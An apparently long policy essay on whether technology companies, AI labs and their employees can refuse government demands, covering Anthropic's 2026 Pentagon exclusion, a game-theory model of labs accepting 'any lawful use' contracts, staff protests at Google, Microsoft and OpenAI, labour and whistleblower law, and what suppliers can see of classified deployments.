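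Anthropic received the heaviest punishment, though by that logic its refusal should have been the easiest. One reason is that Apple faced a court order, so it could argue its case to a judge before anyone penalised it, whereas Anthropic had to sue after the Pentagon had acted. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon had skipped steps the 2018 procurement law requires before an exclusion, but treated this as harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority reasoned that following the steps would not have changed the decision, according to Anthropic's petition for a rehearing, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

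How clear the law is may matter as much as its form. In 2018 US prosecutors wanted Facebook to let them listen to a suspect's encrypted Messenger calls. A federal judge ruled against them, according to a press report cited in Kristen Eichensehr's *Digital Switzerlands* (2019). Apple's different responses in America and Britain follow the same pattern.

Publicity gives a say to people who would otherwise have none, such as customers, staff and legislators. Its effect is easiest to see in the phone company that asked for a court order after the *New York Times* story, because so little else had changed. Refusing is also easier when the public is sympathetic. Rozenshtein notes in *Surveillance Intermediaries* that almost half of Americans sided with Apple. He thinks a phone company that resisted as openly just after September 2001 would have faced denunciations in Congress and customer boycotts,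 and would soon have given in.

Anthropic's publicity probably made a compromise harder. The Pentagon held the company's statements to the press against it, even while telling it privately that a deal was close. Companies F and G refused in complete secrecy, so no official had to be seen backing down. But Anthropic's public criticism also gave it the First Amendment claim it won in California. A company that expects to end up in court therefore has more reason to speak publicly than one hoping for a quiet settlement.

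Whether a company's refusal stops the state depends mostly on how many other suppliers could replace it. When Google left Project Maven, Palantir took over and the programme grew. In the San Bernardino case, only Apple could sign software that the phone would accept, but the FBI needed only the data, which a hacking firm could get without Apple's signature. A company that thinks it is irreplaceable should therefore ask whether anyone else can produce the same result, though it may be unable to find out.

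Being irreplaceable gives a company bargaining power, as Companies A and B had with the NSA, but it also gives the state a reason to coerce the company. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act made sense only if the Pentagon needed Claude.

When a company depends on the state, officials can pressure it in ways unrelated to their demand. In March 2010 Google stopped censoring its Chinese search engine and sent users to its uncensored Hong Kong site. Within months, Eichensehr recounts, it had to replace the automatic redirection with a link in order to renew its licence. BlackBerry, the Canadian phone maker, could take more risk in Pakistan, a smaller market. It announced in 2015 that it would leave the country rather than let the government monitor messages on its network, and the government apparently backed down.

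Two of the phone companies that helped the government after 2001 volunteered before officials could apply any pressure, so their help is not a clear case of companies giving in to pressure. Anthropic had ties to the Pentagon, and its model was already running on classified networks, but it still refused.

Refusing is easier when it also serves the business, as it did when Microsoft fought an American warrant for emails stored in Ireland. *Cooperation or Resistance?* explains that Microsoft stored each customer's data near that customer, so it could easily obey a rule limiting American warrants to data stored in the United States. Google and Facebook constantly moved data around the world and would have struggled to tell which emails the rule covered. The rule Microsoft wanted therefore suited its own systems better than its rivals'.

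The same interest can push companies in the opposite direction. Snowden's leaks in 2013 cost American companies foreign customers, and lawsuits over government demands multiplied in the years that followed. But in 2017, Google, Facebook, Twitter and Amazon supported internet providers that were lobbying Congress to remove some of the providers' privacy obligations to customers. Lavabit is hard to explain by money alone, since Levison closed the only business he had.

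The last factor is whether the state can carry on alone once the company stops. Lavabit and Google had already handed over the encryption keys and the drone software, so neither could take them back by changing its mind. Claude was similar in the short run, since the Pentagon kept using it in the Iran war after the talks had failed. But a model goes out of date, and only its maker can readily produce the next version, so the Pentagon would gradually have come to need Anthropic again if it had not found other suppliers.

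The power to stop helping the state matters little if a company's managers don't want to use it. The phone companies had far more of this power than Google or Anthropic, because the NSA needed access to their networks every day and any of them could have cut off that access. But none is recorded as doing so when the Attorney General withheld his approval in March 2004.

### Check on the state, or its helper?

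Legal scholars have disagreed about how far companies will resist, partly because they began with different cases. *All the President's Spies* (2008), by the UCLA law professor Jon Michaels, documents help that companies gave voluntarily in the years just after September 2001. Eichensehr cites it for Western Union and FedEx as well as the telephone carriers. Michaels saw the informality as the problem, because an informal agreement leaves nothing for Congress or a court to examine, which gave officials reason to prefer it to an order. Samuel writes in *The New Writs of Assistance* that network companies know so much about people that a government with their help could, in theory, learn almost anything about anyone.

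Earlier scholars had feared that a few giant companies would be easier for the state to control than millions of users. Rozenshtein argued that companies of that size are also able to resist, and that they have financial and ideological reasons to. He thought disputes like Apple's over the San Bernardino phone were the likely "new normal".

He argues that a company's resistance also draws in other parts of government, including courts, Congress, and agencies that care about trade or foreign relations. This fits Apple's British case rather well, since the US government pressed the British government on Apple's behalf.

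Yahoo's 2015 email search fits poorly with Rozenshtein's theory. Yahoo had fought the government before, but two years after Snowden's disclosures it reportedly built the search without a legal challenge. Rozenshtein could answer that Yahoo was obeying a secret order, while his theory is about companies refusing to help voluntarily. But he also expected companies to litigate aggressively, and Yahoo did not. *Cooperation or Resistance?* argues that scholars should stop looking for a general tendency, because companies differ and the same company can change over time. Its best example is Western Union, which stopped helping the government and later started again.

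Rozenshtein also did not think that a company's resistance would reflect what the public wants. He warned that companies hold idiosyncratic views on surveillance and that the market does little to correct them. *Beware of Giant Tech Companies Bearing Jurisprudential Gifts* (2021) is blunter: "They are not our friends. They are giant companies."

Eichensehr's account is the most useful for predicting when a company will fight. She found that companies fight when they have a plausible legal argument and can credibly claim to be protecting users from a government, and comply when users and government seem to be on the same side, as when a democracy enforces an ordinary law. She took her title from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who had said that technology companies should become a "Digital Switzerland", roughly the equals of governments and neutral between them. She thought companies fell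 well short of that, since any government can enforce its laws against a company that has staff or assets in its territory.

This fits Apple's behaviour in America well. It is harder to apply in China, because obeying the law there may mean helping the government against users. Apple replied that its customers were better off if it stayed in the country.

Eichensehr's triangle of company, user and government fits a military sale badly, because the government is the user, and the people whom Anthropic's red lines protect may never have touched Claude. Under this model, Google and Anthropic had no obvious reason to refuse, yet both did. Something else must explain their refusals, such as the convictions of founders and staff.

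Eichensehr warned in 2019 that selling AI to armed forces might end companies' pursuit of neutrality. Selling to no military might be bad business, and selling to every military would be dangerous, so companies might end up siding with their own government and its allies. The labs have largely done this. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence work and banned mass surveillance only of Americans, and OpenAI's published limit is on domestic surveillance.

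She also thought that companies' resistance was fragile. A terrorist attack could turn users towards the government, or officials could penalize refusal by banning a company's products. Her examples of heavy pressure came from abroad. In Brazil in 2016, for instance, the authorities arrested a Facebook executive, whom they released a day later. But in 2026 the US government ordered its agencies to stop using an American company's products. Michaels wrote about a government that got what it wanted through friendly requests, and so would have had less reason to expect such an order.

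### Why two labs may both accept

Suppose two equally good labs, A and B, each receive an offer containing an "any lawful use" clause. Both would prefer that nobody used AI for one purpose the clause allows. The numbers below are invented, and only their order matters much.

- The contract is worth 6 in total, and the labs that accept share it equally.
- Each lab gains 4 if both refuse, because the disputed use then does not happen.
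- A lab that accepts loses 1 in reputation and staff morale.
- A lab that refuses alone loses 1 because the government punishes it.

| | B refuses | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets −1, B gets 5 |
| A accepts | A gets 5, B gets −1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B refuses, A gets 5 by accepting and 4 by refusing. If B accepts, A gets 2 by accepting and −1 by refusing. A therefore does better by accepting whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both accept and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had refused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

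Protecting companies from retaliation would not be enough to change the result. Without punishment, a lone refuser would get 0 instead of −1, but accepting would still be better. So even if Anthropic wins its rehearing, its rivals will have much the same reason to sign as before.

A public commitment works if breaking it does the company enough harm. Suppose each lab has promised to refuse and would lose 2 by breaking its promise. Accepting alone now yields 3, less than the 4 from refusing together, so neither lab wants to be the first to give in. But if A expects B to accept, A still accepts, so the promise makes joint refusal possible without guaranteeing it. Each lab refuses whatever the other does only if it would lose more than 3 by breaking the promise. Google's removal of its weapons pledge in 2025 brought criticism from human rights groups but little visible damage, which suggests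 that the real loss can be small.

A large capability lead also changes A's choice if the government would rather buy A's model with A's limits than do without it. If B also refuses the clause, A gets the whole contract and the disputed use does not happen, for a total of 10, compared with 5 if A accepted. If B accepts, the government buys from both, and A gets half the contract without doing the disputed work, for a total of 3, compared with 2 if A accepted. A should therefore refuse whatever B does. But as with any irreplaceable supplier, a government that badly wants A's model may compel A instead of bargaining.

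The simplest change is a shared legal rule. If Congress banned the disputed use, neither lab could win business by allowing it. Both could share the contract and keep the 4, for 7 each. The labs can't easily write such a rule themselves, because competitors who agree on which terms to refuse may be breaking antitrust law.

Repeated offers can help labs keep refusing, even without an agreement between them. If the same offer came every year, each lab could refuse until the other accepted, then accept every year after that. With these numbers, this strategy keeps both labs refusing if they value next year's result at least a third as much as this year's. But each lab has to know what the other has signed, which is difficult when contracts are classified.

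The example is much simpler than the real situation. There were at least four labs in 2026, and xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, so Anthropic could not refuse jointly with all the others. It refused anyway, which suggests that its payoffs were different from those in the example. There, a lab refuses alone only if doing the disputed work itself would lower its payoff by more than 4 instead of 1, that is, only if it cares a great deal about staying out of the work even when the work goes ahead. The example also assumes, as the labs do, that the disputed use is bad. An official who thinks the use is necessary and lawful would see competition between the labs as working as it should.

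### The limits of the record

Four main cases are too few to show which of the six factors decide whether a company can refuse, because several explanations fit each case and the factors tend to occur together. The phone companies' help, for example, was informal, secret and very hard to replace, so nobody can say which of these mattered most. Nearly all the evidence is also American. The few episodes from Britain, China and Pakistan mostly involve American companies that could withdraw a product from the country. A lab facing its own government doesn't have that option.

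The worst gap in the evidence is cooperation that stayed secret. The public knows about the phone companies because of a leak, and about Operation Shamrock because a Senate committee investigated it thirty years later. Cases that were never exposed can't be counted, so the known cases almost certainly make companies look more defiant than they are. Some refusals are hidden too. Companies F and G appear only in a leaked draft, and the court kept the Facebook ruling of 2018 sealed. Secret help seems likely to be the bigger omission, because a company that fights in open court is hard to miss, but this is a guess.

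### An AI lab in late 2026

The legal form of the demand makes it easier for a lab to refuse to sell to the government than to refuse to hand over data. A lab can still decline a contract, though the consequences are now more serious. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) notes that the ruling may let the government use the 2018 law against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what an agency wants. Training a model to decline some tasks is the nearest thing a lab has to Apple's encryption, and the court's majority treated it as grounds for exclusion. A lab that receives a section 702 directive for users' conversations is in much the same position as Yahoo in 2008.

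Publicity helps a company refuse before it signs a contract, but much less afterwards. It is public knowledge that the Pentagon wants "any lawful use" in its AI contracts, so a lab that objects can say why. Once its model is running on a classified network, the lab may not know about uses it would object to.

A company's refusal is unlikely to stop the state when substitutes are available, as the Pentagon's quick replacement of Claude showed. The exception is a model with no equal, which may be why officials kept discussing Mythos with Anthropic during the lawsuits. When CNBC asked Emil Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said it was not using it for war or supply-chain work, according to Freedom Bunker. His answer does not rule out other uses.

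The largest labs earn only a small part of their income from defence contracts, so they can afford to lose them. But they rent much of their computing power from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell to the Pentagon. Hegseth's order that defence contractors stop all business with Anthropic would have applied to those companies. According to Mondaq, a permanent injunction now blocks the wider measures, and a lab's ability to survive a refusal may depend heavily on whether the injunction holds.

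The business case for refusing is less clear for an AI lab than it was for Apple, which sold privacy to people buying phones. Some customers will like a supplier with principles, and foreign customers may like one that can say no to Washington. Others will wonder whether they can rely on a model that its maker restricts. *Cooperation or Resistance?* notes that an ordinary Delaware company is legally meant to make profits for its shareholders. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which lets their directors weigh a stated purpose against profit. That gives some legal cover to managers who want to refuse, but doesn't oblige anyone to.

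A government can keep using a model it already has, and Trump's June ban on disabling models that troops depend on removes one way to stop it. A lab therefore has little power over the version it has delivered, but it has more over the next one as long as that version is better than what other labs sell.

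## Could an AI lab's employees refuse?

A lab has leverage over a government mainly because only the lab can easily make the next version of its model, and its staff do that work. In March 2016, while Apple was fighting the FBI in court, the *New York Times* reported that some Apple engineers might resign rather than write the software the FBI wanted. The court order applied to Apple, and American courts do not force individuals to stay in a job. If those engineers had left, Apple would have had to find other people who knew iOS well enough to write the software.

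Few protests go that far. Staff usually start with something that risks less.

### What staff can do

| Action | What gives it force | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Object inside the company | Managers may share the doubts, or not have thought of them | Managers can ignore it at no cost |
| Sign a public letter | Bad publicity; signatories learn how many others agree | A signature doesn't commit anyone to leave |
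| Decline a task | The work stops if few others can do it | A manager can reassign the work or dismiss the person |
| Leave together | The company loses skills it can't quickly replace | It needs many people, or a few very important ones, and somewhere to go |
| Form a union | The employer may have to negotiate, and members can strike | The law limits the subjects of negotiation |
| Disclose information | Outsiders can act on facts they didn't have | Contracts, secrecy laws and the risk to a career |

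Most of the ways employees can refuse depend on how hard they are to replace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing an ordinary engineer costs a lab $1 million in hiring and lost time. If 600 people sign a letter and 2 per cent of them eventually leave, the lab loses 12 people and $12 million, which is small beside a large defence contract. But if one researcher's departure delays the next model by a month, the lab could lose far more than $12 million.

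Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, tried to stop Google's Pentagon deal in 2026. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) writes that he expected Google not to care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit. He thought ten hard-to-replace people might be enough, or perhaps one if it was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its work on the Gemini models.

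### A threat that worked: OpenAI, 2023

The most successful staff threat at an AI lab was over who led the company, not its dealings with the government. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By the following week more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered all of them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors left.

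The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it would have been left with almost no staff. The threat to leave was believable because nearly all employees had joined it and Microsoft was ready to hire them. Many also had money at stake, since the dismissal had put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

Staff who want their lab to turn down a government have a weaker position on each of these points. They are asking the company to give up money, their colleagues disagree about the politics, and a rival that hires them may have signed the same contract. Even if managers agreed to refuse, the government might not accept it.

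### Protests that failed, and one that partly worked

In November 2018 Microsoft won a contract worth up to $479 million to adapt its HoloLens headset for American soldiers. The headset shows digital information over the wearer's view, and the Army wanted it to increase soldiers' "lethality". In February 2019 more than 100 employees signed a letter asking Microsoft to cancel the contract. Some said they had joined to build the headset for other purposes and had no say in its use as a weapon.

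Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, refused within days. He said Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. The company had already said that staff with ethical objections could ask to move to other projects. A transfer spares an individual from doing the work but doesn't stop it. In 2021 the Army signed a follow-on deal worth up to $21.9 billion.

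Google responded more harshly in 2024, when employees held sit-ins at its offices in New York and California over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government and military. Google dismissed 28 people, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026), and the organisers later put the total at about 50. Google said the dismissed employees had disrupted other people's work, and the contract continued.

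Microsoft did change course in 2025, after press coverage. In August the *Guardian* and two Israeli outlets reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated, and in September it cut the unit off from some services. Employees had protested for more than a year, and Microsoft had dismissed several of them, but the company credited the *Guardian*'s reporting, which gave it evidence that the customer had broken its terms. Disclosure can work when petitions fail if it shows that a customer has broken the company's terms. On a classified network, few people at a lab could learn such facts, and those who did could go to prison for revealing them.

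### The letters of February 2026

While Anthropic faced the Pentagon's deadline in February, staff at its competitors began organising on its behalf. The best-known result was an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". Signatories asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

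The letter had more than 200 signatures on 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). It soon had over 450, almost 400 of them from Google. About half the signatories were anonymous, but the organisers, who said they had no link to any AI company, verified every signatory's employer (Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). By 10 March the letter had nearly 900 signatures.

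The letter's organisers were trying to keep two competing labs from accepting terms neither wanted. They wrote that the Pentagon was making each company fear the others would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Letting people at both companies see each other's views helps with that. But only executives could sign a contract, and Google could not learn from a staff letter whether OpenAI's managers would hold out.

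OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal on 27 February, while the letter was still collecting signatures. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI since November 2024, resigned, saying that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation deserved more deliberation than they had received. According to Nolan, customers also boycotted ChatGPT, and Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. OpenAI's critics obtained some changes to the terms, but it is impossible to separate the staff's influence from the customers'.

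On 9 March more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, filed an amicus brief (a submission by outsiders to a court case) supporting Anthropic. They warned that punishing Anthropic would damage American competitiveness in AI, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). They signed as individuals. Objecting this way was fairly safe because they were criticising the government rather than their employers. Their companies also stood to gain if the courts limited the Pentagon's power to punish suppliers.

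### Google's classified contract

Turner had begun campaigning inside Google over a different customer, the Department of Homeland Security, after its officers killed two people in January. He soon turned to the Pentagon. He posted in an internal discussion channel and privately asked colleagues who reacted with a heart to sign a petition to Dean. About 250 people signed within a day or two. He also sent Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, a 25-page proposal with contract wording and oversight methods. By his account, senior managers insisted that Google would not sign a deal without restrictions, and nobody acted on the proposal.

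On 27 April more than 600 Google employees wrote to Sundar Pichai asking Google to reject all classified work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice-presidents. Google had proposed contract language against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the signatories no longer thought such red lines were enough, because they believed nobody could enforce them on a network that Google couldn't see into.

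Within a day, *The Information* reported that Google had signed. The contract lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. It advises against using Gemini for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons without proper human supervision, but experts cited by Nolan said this wording does not bind the Pentagon. The contract gives Google no right "to control or veto" the government's decisions, according to Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*. Google must change its safety filters if the government asks.

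Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would avoid some kinds of domestic surveillance, and that Google's did not. He added that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, so other clauses might weaken the guarantee.

Google's managers defended the deal in a memo, telling staff that the company "proudly" worked with the military and would continue to. They could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms, and that refusing would carry legal and business risks. This was a serious argument after what had happened to Anthropic. Google depends on many federal contracts besides Maven, and its shareholders could fairly ask why it should risk them over uses that the Pentagon said it didn't want.

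According to Turner's shorter Substack account, Hassabis said that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner replied that Hassabis had co-written the 2025 post announcing principles that no longer included Google's weapons pledge. Hassabis and Dean had both personally pledged in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons.

Turner resigned in June. Dean left Google in August, although Pichai tried to keep him. No public evidence connects his departure with the contract, and Turner doubts that Dean ever used his position to oppose the deal. If Turner is right, nobody has yet tested whether one very important researcher could stop a government contract by threatening to leave.

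More resignations followed in the autumn. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, left in early October and told the BBC that Google's oversight was not good enough for classified military work. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked on electricity grids, resigned later that month over the company's work with the American and Israeli militaries (Financial Express, *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*). She had stopped working the day after Google announced its contract, using sick leave and holiday. She later said petitions had not been enough and "we should have gone on strike this year" (HR NEWS, *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*).

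### Why 2018 ended differently

| Protest | Numbers | Share of the workforce | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 signed; a dozen or more resigned | About 5 per cent | Google did not renew the contract |
| Microsoft headset, 2019 | More than 100 signed | Well under 1 per cent | Microsoft kept the contract |
| OpenAI, 2023 | More than 700 threatened to leave | Over 90 per cent | The board reversed its decision |
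| Google and Nimbus, 2024 | Dozens joined the protests | Well under 1 per cent | Google dismissed staff and kept the contract |
| Google's classified deal, 2026 | About 1,000 signed; at least three resigned | About 0.5 per cent | Google signed and kept the contract |

Far fewer people signed in 2026 than in 2018, from a workforce more than twice as large, but the drop in signatures may overstate the drop in opposition. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, says staff had fewer internal mailing lists for spreading the word than in 2018. One DeepMind researcher told her that some colleagues had never heard of the letter because nobody was communicating about the deal internally. A third of those who signed in April did so anonymously for fear of retaliation, according to The Next Web. The share who signed would also be much higher among the DeepMind staff who build Gemini, though no one has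 published that figure.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, studied six years of such protests in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). He concluded that the protests had succeeded because AI researchers shared a culture and because companies were competing for too few of them. He was unsure whether either condition would last.

The second condition still holds for the best researchers. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few of them pay packages worth more than $100 million. After several years of layoffs, it holds less well for other employees of large technology companies. The shared culture has probably weakened more. In 2018 many AI researchers had recently come from universities and thought of military work as something other people did. By 2026 Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic had all agreed to supply their models to the Pentagon.

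That also made it harder to avoid military work by resigning. A researcher who left Google over Maven could join another leading lab that did no such work. In 2026 only Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms, and even it wanted to keep its other defence business.

Google's managers also faced a different decision. In 2018 they could let a $15 million contract expire, and the Pentagon did not punish them for it. In 2026 they had to decide whether to sign a new contract, with much more money at stake, two months after the Pentagon had tried to cut a competitor off from its customers. A protest of the same size would have had much more to overcome. This difference probably mattered most, but comparing two protests can't separate its effect from that of the smaller number of signatures.

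### What American law protects

In every American state except Montana, private employers can normally dismiss staff for any reason the law doesn't specifically forbid, a rule called employment at will. The First Amendment restrains only the government, so Google can dismiss someone for a speech that the Pentagon could not lawfully punish.

The main exception is the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. It clearly covers a joint letter about pay or safety at work, but it may not cover a letter objecting to a customer, because the objection has to be connected with the employees' own interests as employees.

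The Supreme Court drew part of this line in 1953. Technicians at a North Carolina television station were in a contract dispute, but they handed out leaflets that attacked the station's programmes and didn't mention the dispute. The court upheld their dismissal for disloyalty. An AI researcher who publicly calls a model unfit for war, and says nothing about working conditions, is in a rather similar position. The researcher would have a better case after asking for the right not to work on weapons, because that right is a condition of employment.

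A dispute at Google nearly led to a ruling on this question. In 2019 the company dismissed several employees, some of whom had campaigned against its work for US Customs and Border Protection. In 2021 the acting general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, took the view that the campaign was protected. The parties settled before the board could decide.

The act also doesn't cover supervisors or managers, so the senior people who are hardest to replace may have the least protection. It probably didn't cover the more than 20 directors and vice-presidents who signed the April letter. Employees who stay at work but refuse particular tasks are generally unprotected, because the board treats this as a partial strike. They can stop work altogether, but only over a dispute the act covers.

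Many states also forbid employers to fire someone for refusing to break the law. These rules would rarely protect an employee who objects to work done under an "any lawful use" clause, because that work is legal. California doesn't enforce most agreements that stop staff from joining a competitor, which makes a threat to leave more believable.

### Whistleblowers

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers at the largest developers whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, roughly one that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. But its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity by the federal government, so the law would give little protection to a researcher worried about the Pentagon's lawful use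 of a model.

A separate federal law protects employees of defence contractors who report lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a danger to public health or safety connected with a Pentagon contract. They can report to Congress, an inspector general or certain managers, among others. The law doesn't protect employees who go to a newspaper or who object on moral grounds to a lawful use. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers nationwide, but it does not appear to have become law.

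Contracts can keep people quiet even where the law would protect them. In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns (Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*). Weeks earlier, reporters had found that OpenAI could cancel departing employees' shares if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, a practice OpenAI has since dropped.

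Liguori and Kirsch revealed a similar clause in DeepMind's British contracts. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, a Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. Google then removed the lifelong part from new staff's contracts. British law voids any term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, but one employee thought the clause could intimidate people even if no court would enforce it.

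### Britain and the DeepMind union

British employees have more protection than American ones. An employer needs a fair reason to dismiss anyone with two years' service, or six months' from January 2027. But refusing a lawful and reasonable instruction can be a fair reason, so a researcher who declines to work on a military model still risks dismissal. The law protects whistleblowers from their first day when they make disclosures in the public interest about matters such as crimes or dangers to health and safety.

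Some staff at DeepMind's London headquarters are trying to form what would be the first union at a leading AI lab. In the spring, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted 98 per cent in favour of seeking recognition. Only existing union members voted, although some headlines reported that DeepMind's staff had voted to unionise. The members wanted Google to restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

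On 20 May Google declined to recognise the CWU and a second union, Unite, but agreed to talks through a public mediation body (Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026)). The talks failed, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can order a ballot and make an employer recognise a union that wins it (Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026)). Google said it had acted in good faith throughout.

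At the start of December the staff had still not voted. About 1,000 to 1,200 people would be eligible, depending on the report, and the union needs more votes for than against. The 98 per cent is a poor guide to how they will vote. In November, staff at the games company Rockstar voted 75.3 per cent against a union, on a turnout of 93.2 per cent, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). The comparison is loose because Rockstar's staff were voting mainly about pay and conditions.

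Winning recognition might not give the DeepMind staff what they want. When the committee imposes recognition, the employer has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. Google could agree to discuss military work but would not have to. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), an article sympathetic to the union, says Google is relying on this limit.

British law generally protects a union from being sued over a strike only if the strike is part of a trade dispute, meaning one mainly about matters such as terms of employment or the allocation of work. In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup Final to South Africa, in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute, but one of the judges, Lord Denning, suggested it could have been if the union had first asked for a contract term allowing members to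 refuse such broadcasts. Later judges warned unions against disguising a political dispute in this way. The DeepMind staff's demand for an individual right to refuse is close to what Denning described, so it is probably their safest ground for a strike.

A strike at DeepMind could matter more than most strikes. Steinhorn reports that the office has had no layoffs in years because managers worry about losing scarce researchers. Some members have proposed "research strikes", in which they would stop improving Gemini. The Pentagon could keep using the version it had, and Google's American staff might take over the work, but the company would risk falling behind its competitors. Nobody has tried a research strike on any scale.

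### When staff favour the government's side

Protests give a lopsided picture of what staff think, because people content with a contract rarely write letters about it. The best evidence is an old survey of 160 American AI professionals, which Catherine Aiken, Rebecca Kagan and Michael Page published in 2020 for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. More than three-quarters felt positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects. They were more willing when a project had a humanitarian purpose, and many were attracted by interesting problems and unusual resources.

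A larger survey of researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, by Baobao Zhang and colleagues (2021), found strong opposition to work on lethal autonomous weapons but much less to work on military logistics. The two results are consistent, since most people in both surveys seem to have judged the work by its use rather than by who the customer was. Neither survey shows what staff think in 2026, after a war with Iran and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

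Some people in the industry have gone beyond accepting military work and joined the military themselves. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels to advise it, including Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer.

Staff like these could make it harder for a lab to refuse, by arguing inside the company that an elected government should decide how to defend the country, or by leaving for a competitor that accepts the work. If the government ordered a lab to change its model, a few willing engineers might be enough to do it even if the others refused. The phone companies that agreed within days in 2001 did so through employees who already held security clearances and worked with the NSA. A lab that does classified work will have such employees too.

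Anthropic's staff did not publicly protest when Amodei refused the Pentagon. Perhaps they agreed with his red lines, or trust him. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that Anthropic's people were "Dario-pilled", meaning devoted to their chief executive. This is a rival's opinion, but if it is right, the same loyalty that helped Amodei refuse could also help him accept a deal later.

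## What happens to refusal when few people know, or when AI does the work?

Employees can object only to work they know about, and objecting gives them leverage only while the lab or its customer needs their help. Classified contracts keep most of a lab's staff from learning what the customer does with the model. Automation reduces the number of people whose help is needed.

### What a supplier sees on a classified network

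Anthropic's part in a classified deployment largely ends when it hands Claude to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. According to undisputed evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company can't read the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A model in use doesn't change by itself, so Anthropic has to train a new one to change its behavior. The cloud company and the Pentagon then test the new model, without Anthropic's supervision, before anyone uses it in operations. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

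The Pentagon's argument changed during the California case. On 17 March Emil Michael, its negotiator, declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates, and the government later argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version. A lab that wanted to refuse by withholding the next version would have to decide without knowing how the Pentagon had used the previous one.

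A supplier may learn about a use only by chance. Michael's complaint that Anthropic had questioned Claude's part in an overseas operation turned out to rest on a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a Pentagon software supplier. Judge Lin could not tell from the evidence whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the legality of the operation or something else. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use. Michael still listed the questioning among his reasons for calling the company a risk, which gives other suppliers reason to be careful about asking.

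### Who has a clearance

A company needs a clearance to do classified work, and so does each employee who does it. The US government normally clears only American citizens, after a background investigation that can take many months. Even cleared employees may learn only what their job requires, so at a lab with thousands of staff, a few dozen might know that a particular project exists, and fewer might know what it is for. Managers generally decide whom to put forward for clearance, and someone who objects to military work is unlikely to volunteer.

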